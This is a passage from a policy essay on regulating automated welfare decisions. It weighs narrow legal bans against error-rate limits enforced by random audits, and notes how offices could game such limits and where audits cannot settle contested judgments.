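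A legislature could also pass a narrow ban, such as forbidding authorities to use nationality as a sign of fraud or to calculate a fortnight's earnings by dividing a year's income by 26. An inspector could check compliance with either rule by examining the system once, without judging how attentive anyone had been. Such rules would have covered practices used in the Dutch and Australian scandals, although income averaging was already unlawful and the Australian government used it anyway.

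Where an automated system would be acceptable if it were accurate enough, legislators could limit the share of decisions that are wrong and let each office choose how to meet the limit, whether with better software, skilled overseers or caseworkers who decide everything themselves. Suppose the law allowed no more than 1% of refusals to be wrong. An inspector could choose 300 refusals at random and decide them again from the original evidence. If she found no mistakes, she could be 95% confident that the office was within the limit. At an hour per file, this would take one person about eight weeks. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban stress that good oversight needs dedicated staff, time and money, and agencies usually automate to save all of these. With an error limit, an office could work out whether automation still saved money after paying for the oversight needed to meet it.

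A badly designed limit would be easy to evade. An office could avoid wrongful refusals by paying everyone who applied, so the law would need a limit on wrongful payments too. An office could also meet a limit on its average error rate while making far more errors about one group, such as people who recently lost their jobs. The law could set limits for particular groups, but someone would have to choose the groups.

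Error limits work best where people can agree on the right answer. Two careful caseworkers will usually agree on whether a claimant's income was below a stated amount, but they may disagree about whether a parent is fit to keep a child. An inspector who decided the parent's case again would only add a third opinion. In such cases, a fair hearing before a competent person may be the best protection a law can offer.

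Even a strict limit permits some mistakes. If an office refuses 5,000 people a year and 1% of the refusals are wrong, it complies with the law while leaving 50 eligible people unpaid. The housing claimant could be one of them, and she would still need someone who can look at her payslips and has the authority to pay her.
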